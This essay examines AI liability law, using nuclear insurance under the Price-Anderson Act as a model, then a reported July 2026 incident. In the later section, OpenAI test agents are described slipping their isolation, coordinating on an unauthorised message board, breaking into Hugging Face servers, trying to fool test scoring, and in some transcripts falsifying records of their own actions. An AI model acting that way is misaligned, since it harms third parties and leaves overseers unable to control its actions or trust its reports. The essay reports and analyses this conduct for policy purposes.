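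In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would declare the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous, as Weil recommends. But developers would be strictly liable only after a model had killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, done more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Smaller accidents would count only if they added up to one of the numerical thresholds within 12 months, and the bill doesn't provide for punitive damages.

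Weil had criticised a similar idea in 2024, when Anthropic suggested holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". Under the model bill, a developer that can pay at most $20 billion and runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion loss would have an expected liability of $2 million, while the expected harm would be $100 million.

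## Nuclear liability and insurance as a model for AI

In the 1950s, American power companies faced a similar gap between what they might owe and what they could pay. The government wanted them to build nuclear reactors, but nobody could say how likely a serious accident was, and the companies could not find affordable insurance against one. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started. The act requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their total liability. Some writers want a similar law for AI.

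### Compulsory insurance and a cap

Under the original act, owners of large reactors had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. Insurers pooled their money so that no single company had to cover a whole accident. The government promised up to $500 million more, and victims could recover at most $560 million in total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only if an accident happens.

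The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts for 2025. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, owners pay up to about $158 million for each of their reactors, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds a second layer of about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners owe up to 5 percent more, which brings the total to just over $16 billion. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide further relief.

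Reactor owners pay for the second layer in equal shares per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The owner of a single reactor would therefore pay about 1 percent of it, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another. This gives owners a reason to worry about one another's safety, but no extra reason to be careful at their own plants. That extra reason has to come from regulation, insurers' inspections and the owner's fear of losing its reactor.

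### The Supreme Court on remote accidents

A group living near Duke Power's reactors in the Carolinas argued that the cap unconstitutionally deprived accident victims of compensation, and a federal district court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Env. Study Group* (1978). The justices accepted that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but they considered an accident costing more than $560 million extremely unlikely and noted that Congress had committed to act if one happened.

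The Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) says the justices jumped the hurdles of standing to reach this question. The neighbours could sue because the reactors would warm nearby lakes and release a little radiation in normal operation, and because the company would probably not have built them without the cap. Wagner could point to no such everyday harm when he sued over the Large Hadron Collider.

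The justices reversed the low-probability, high-impact argument by treating the unlikelihood of a disaster as a reason to limit what victims could recover. This reasoning is in some tension with itself, because if losses above the cap are so improbable, covering them should cost little and the industry should hardly need the cap. The best answer is that companies and insurers also fear ruin, and an insurer has to hold money against a large loss even if it thinks the loss will almost certainly never happen.

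### The Reactor Safety Study

By then the government had estimated the probability. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act. The NRC, which took over the commission's regulatory work, published it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study.

The Reactor Safety Study used event trees, which start with a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. It used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail, based on the failure rates of its parts. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both happen together once in 100,000 years. The study put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

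Multiplying this way can badly underestimate the risk if failures share a cause. Suppose two backup pumps each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, they fail together at least one time in 1,000.

An independent review in 1978 listed the handling of common-cause failures among the study's weaknesses, along with poor data and doubtful statistics. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought its stated margins of error were "greatly understated". In a statement its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979, the NRC accepted these criticisms and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs,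 because an error shared by the estimates can matter less in a comparison than in an absolute figure.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed much of a reactor's core (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). If American reactors had by then run for a combined 500 years, the chance of at least one such accident was only 2.5 percent on the study's estimate. The accident gave the public good reason to doubt that estimate, though one accident can't prove it wrong.

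But the accident improved engineers' opinion of the method. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study regained its credibility because it had identified safety weaknesses that led to Three Mile Island. This is an encouraging precedent for similar models of AI risk, which can reveal a dangerous sequence of events even if their final probability estimates are unreliable.

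### What a premium says about probability

Trout's 2025 paper on regulation by insurance cites a 1981 study that used nuclear premiums to infer how often insurers expected serious core damage. The result was about once in 400 reactor-years, 50 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. If the premiums dated from after Three Mile Island, however, insurers could have raised them in response to the accident, which would make the figure less impressive as a forecast.

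Current premiums show how much such a calculation depends on its assumptions. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If insurers expected to pay out all of their premiums in claims, and every accident used up the full cover, the premium would imply one accident in about 455 years. If they aimed to pay out only about half, as insurers typically do, it would imply one in about 900 years. If a typical accident also used up only half the cover, the rate would return to one in about 455 years. Claims from Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available, and never reached the second layer.

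Insurers charge for uncertainty and for the capital they put at risk, as well as for expected claims. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover for AI catastrophes to cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. At 8 percent, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year, or $15 million, for risking the $300 million, $9 million is left for expected claims. That is enough only if the annual chance of a total loss is 3 percent or less, compared with the 8 percent someone would get by reading the premium directly as a probability.

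A shortage of capital can move prices much further. After insurers lost $32.5 billion on September 11, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Part of the increase corrected an earlier mistake, since insurers had been covering terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge, but they also had less money and were frightened. Prices can also be too low, because insurers entering a new market sometimes undercharge to win customers and collect data on losses. A jury or regulator could use an insurer's price as evidence that someone with money at stake took a risk seriously, but would need to see the insurer's model to learn how likely the insurer thought the harm was.

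### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear system for frontier AI developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected.

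The developer would be strictly liable for these events. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the business that deployed the model. This would reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to each developer, because they would not also be covering other defendants for the same accident. The law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less with AI without making them more careful.

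Because the definition includes near misses, people injured in a small accident that could have become a catastrophe would also benefit from strict liability. But they would recover only their own losses, without the punitive damages that Weil wants. Trout would instead charge developers for the risk of catastrophe through insurance premiums, which they pay every year whether or not anything goes wrong. Like Weil, Trout expects insurers to curb companies' overconfidence. The company that releases the most powerful model soonest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, a problem known as the winner's curse.

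### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make people less careful because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the 2025 paper, Trout asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

Insurance has the most potential to reduce risk where companies already take too little care and neither customers nor courts correct this. Insurers must also make the effort to reduce risk, which is more likely if they sell a few large policies, specialise in the industry, face little competition and could lose heavily in a catastrophe. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. The insurance appears to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but to have done little about frequent small releases, or made them worse.

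The liability rule also affects how much insurers gain from preventing accidents. A liability insurer can save money by preventing them or by helping its customers avoid blame, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings secret. Courts in negligence cases often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may even prefer low safety standards. Strict liability removes most of these incentives, which is one reason Trout favours it.

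Frontier AI meets the conditions that concern the industry better than those that concern insurers. A few companies are racing for a large market, safety research benefits competitors who didn't pay for it, and one serious accident could damage all of them. But the technology changes quickly, there is little case law, and insurers have no record of catastrophic AI losses. Insurers have also struggled to reduce losses caused by criminals, and criminals would cause many of the feared AI disasters.

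Trout therefore expects little from a law requiring about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and would not let them use such subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell this much, so developers would have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government would force insurers into a pool.

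Nuclear plant owners also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. A mutual for AI might have similar influence, and could borrow engineers from the developers.

The premium itself might not change companies' behavior much. At 8 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year, about 1 percent of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2025. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If Trout is right, they might pay the premium and carry on as before. The insurer would influence them mainly through its conditions for cover, such as required security measures.

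### Which AI losses insurers cover

As of late 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the kinds of harm that AI had already caused. A developer whose model gives a business wrong information might claim under a policy for professional errors, and one whose model causes an injury through a physical product might claim under general liability. Few policies mentioned AI, which leaves room for disputes, although courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

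Some insurers had begun to write exclusions for AI, while others were moving towards explicit cover for small losses. Trout cites a November 2025 trade-press report that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was introducing exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers were piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots' invented answers. Insurers can count these mistakes and learn from them.

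Trout thinks existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude catastrophic risks such as warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one error. Trout estimates that even a company that combined several of the largest policies on the market could not get more than $20 billion of cover. That is twice Weil's figure of $10 billion, but only 2 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

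### Caps, subsidies and borders

A liability cap works as a subsidy, because the developer doesn't pay for harm above it. If a developer has a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $100 million, but a $200 billion cap would reduce the developer's expected liability to $20 million. The developer would then have no financial reason to spend $30 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

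Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a high cap backed by funds is an improvement. That is true, but the claim that a higher cap would not produce more care is wrong for any expensive precaution that mainly prevents the worst disasters. The NRC requires nuclear owners to take many such precautions anyway, and Trout agrees that insurance cannot replace regulation.

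A $200 billion cap would also be hard to fund. If insurers supplied $20 billion and five developers shared the rest through retrospective premiums, each would owe $36 billion, compared with $158 million for each nuclear reactor. Large companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet might be able to pay that. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But much of that value could disappear after an AI catastrophe, when victims would need compensation.

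Exclusive liability, under which victims could sue only the developer, would also give users less reason to be careful. A reactor's operator controls it, but a business can connect an AI model to a power grid against the developer's advice, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Trout responds that users have less control as models become more autonomous. This may be true of a model that escapes human control, but it is less convincing for deliberate misuse.

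Reactors also stay in one place, under one country's law. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, victims can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes them anything. Courts would have to decide which country's law applied, and some countries lack the courts or insurers to compensate victims. An American cap on liability might not bind a foreign judge, so a developer could buy all the insurance its own government required and still face unlimited claims abroad.

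Even for nuclear power, international coverage is limited. An international convention currently provides up to about $57 million for an accident in the United States, less than half a percent of the domestic fund. Tran also asks why taxpayers should back private AI companies, when governments that support vaccines or nuclear power can point to a clear public benefit.

In 1957, power companies would not build reactors without insurance and a cap on their liability, so they had good reason to accept a law that included both. AI developers already sell their models without insurance against catastrophe, so they have less to gain from a law that makes them buy it.

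## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and code. The known damage was to computer systems and data, far less severe than the catastrophes that AI laws describe. Insurers price most risks from past losses, but before the intrusion, warnings about AI systems escaping their developers' control had long rested on laboratory tests and argument.

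### What the agents did

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and began exchanging messages. OpenAI says in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

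Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the software that scored the test. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some wrote in their reasoning that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face but did so anyway, and a few refused.

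There have been other incidents. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). By 9 October, Anthropic had disclosed a breach involving its own models.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

A claimant in a negligence case has to show that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the danger. Before July 2026, she might have had to argue that AI systems in general were known to pursue unintended goals. She can now point to a particular kind of failure that OpenAI had seen signs of for weeks.

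In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

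OpenAI concedes in its summary that, with hindsight, some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the technical report has "could have" instead. A claimant would prefer the summary's wording, and a defence lawyer would emphasise "hindsight". But when staff decided in June to let the test continue, they already knew that agents were misusing the company's network.

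OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that OpenAI left out a precaution it had largely built and that the precaution would have worked, and both points help a claimant. OpenAI could answer that its investigators improved the monitoring after the incident, so the version available in July might have missed the warning signs.

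Other developers have had notice of this risk since OpenAI published its findings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. A developer that now runs such tests without monitoring will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen its agents hacking a third party. But the notice is limited to that kind of harm. A claimant's injury must come from the danger that made the conduct careless, so the July intrusion would do little to help victims of an AI-assisted pandemic establish liability.

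### Near misses and rare accidents

Engineers use near misses to estimate the rate of accidents too rare to count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactors since 1979. For each near miss, analysts estimate q, the chance that it would have become a serious accident given the safety systems that still worked. They add these chances and divide by the total operating time, T:

accident rate ≈ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / T.

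If there are ten near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a serious accident, the expected rate is one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Analysts can estimate that chance because they know what else had to fail to cause an accident. If two of three pumps stopped, they can use the failure rate of the third.

Nobody has a comparable estimate of q for the July intrusion. To kill many people, the agents would have had to reach systems that lives depend on and do something destructive there. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In Tokson's chain of probabilities, the intrusion is evidence that capable systems can act against their developers' wishes, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance that this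 would lead to extinction.

T is just as difficult to determine. The number of test runs, the obvious choice, is a poor measure because these agents did not act independently. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that were on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Counting one event is therefore closer to the truth than counting 700. With only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it, even if T is known exactly.

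The test was also unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

That is reassuring about each run, but customers run far more tasks than testers do. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 test runs leads to an intrusion, but only 1 in 100,000 customer tasks does. Then 50,000 test runs would produce 50 intrusions, and 100 million customer tasks would produce 1,000. An analyst who applied the test rate to customers would predict 100,000 intrusions. One who looked only at the lower customer rate might wrongly conclude that customers' agents were the smaller problem.

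No one has a complete count of near misses, either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small, but it could not rule out others. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to search training data to learn how often similar incidents occurred. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

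Liability may discourage such reporting, as it can discourage research into misuse. METR's investigators acknowledge worrying about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. American aviation regulators handle a similar problem by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

### Claims under existing law

A hacking victim who loses at least $5,000 can sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The law firm Dickinson Wright considers this hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. A claimant could argue that OpenAI knew enough after the June alert, but knowing that agents had broken rules inside the company is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face. The probability of the intrusion would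 matter in a negligence claim, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

By early November, OpenAI faced at least two suits over its agents' conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. The computer crime law generally requires knowing conduct, and private claimants under either law have to show a loss of their own. That could be difficult for a group that wasn't hacked, and evidence about the chance of a future catastrophe would not help show one.

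Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law. The attorney general would therefore have to prove unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising ChatGPT as safer than it is. He also wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Probability does matter for that request, because the order would concern future harm. The July intrusion is good evidence that more hacking is a realistic threat, but he would need to show more to justify halting new models altogether.

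### Bills on AI agents

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make businesses liable for knowingly operating an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss. It would also make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

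Hawley's bill requires fault, although his slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like strict liability. Courts would consider probability when applying the words "reckless" and "reasonable". Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, and a court deciding whether safeguards were reasonable would compare the risk with their cost. Judges would also have to decide whose recklessness counts, since software has no conscious state of mind that a court could examine.

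The developer's rule would fit the July intrusion more easily. OpenAI had reason to know that its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they did so. A claimant could argue about safeguards without first showing that an intrusion was likely. OpenAI could reply that it had to remove some safeguards to measure the models' abilities. That justifies weakening the restrictions on a model, but not leaving the environment it runs in unmonitored.

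The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general seek orders against companies that commit or attempt a hacking offence. The attorneys general would have to prove an offence, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Whether the final bill requires fault will determine what a claimant would have to prove and whether the probability of harm would matter. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

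### The Trump administration's preference for liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) also reports that on 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

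This policy would not change what claimants have to prove. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents establish how careful a developer must be. The policy also relies on harm happening first, although in June the same administration had forced Anthropic to suspend models without waiting for a court to find harm. The demand for disclosure may be more useful than the threat of lawsuits if it produces a better record of near misses.

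### Contracts that make customers responsible

One large AI provider has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright. Suppose a shop uses that provider's AI as an agent, and the agent hacks a supplier. The supplier never agreed to those terms, so it can still sue the provider. It will probably sue the shop too, since American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The supplier would still have to prove fault or intent. If the shop pays, the contract may prevent it from recovering the money from the provider.

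The value of a contract term that shifts liability from an AI developer to its customer depends partly on the probability of harm. A customer who accepts such a term is in effect insuring the developer, usually without access to the developer's records of how often agents misbehave. A small business may also be unable to pay for the damage from a large intrusion, so the victim would have to rely on a claim against the developer. The AI LEAD Act would make terms that unreasonably restrict a developer's liability unenforceable, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Such a term would not have helped OpenAI in July, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had no customer to shift liability to.

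### Ordinary hacking or a warning of catastrophe

For supporters of catastrophe rules, the intrusion answers the complaint that loss of control is speculation. The court that dismissed Wagner's collider suit required a "credible threat of harm", and a company worried about escaped agents can now point to Hugging Face, which such agents hacked. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to 12 months.

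The complaint that the risks are speculative clearly no longer holds for hacking. But Amodei's prediction goes much further than the evidence from July. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but they also obstructed one another's work and, in the period METR studied, never found a general way to fool the scoring software.

Hawley, by contrast, says he doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and wants to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world". The size of the known harm supports his position. OpenAI's summary gives no dollar figure for the damage, but stolen credentials and copied files would ordinarily cost far less than the $1 billion threshold in recent AI laws. The federal hacking statute's threshold is only $5,000, and courts already know how to value such losses.

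These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because small intrusions can be a matter for ordinary law and still indicate a larger danger. How much danger they indicate depends on how quickly intrusions become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose ten intrusions a year cost at least $10 million each. If intrusions ten times as costly are ten times rarer, one will cost at least $1 billion about every ten years. If they are 100 times rarer, that will happen about every 1,000 years. Seismologists have measured this relationship for earthquakes, but nobody has measured it for intrusions by AI agents. An attack that killed many people also might not resemble a larger version of July's intrusion.

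Unlike Weil's punitive damages, ordinary damages for hacking would not charge a developer for any larger danger. The July intrusion closely resembles his example of the drug trial. A jury could use the intrusion to find that OpenAI's agents pursued goals the company never intended, but it would need another source for the probability of a catastrophe.
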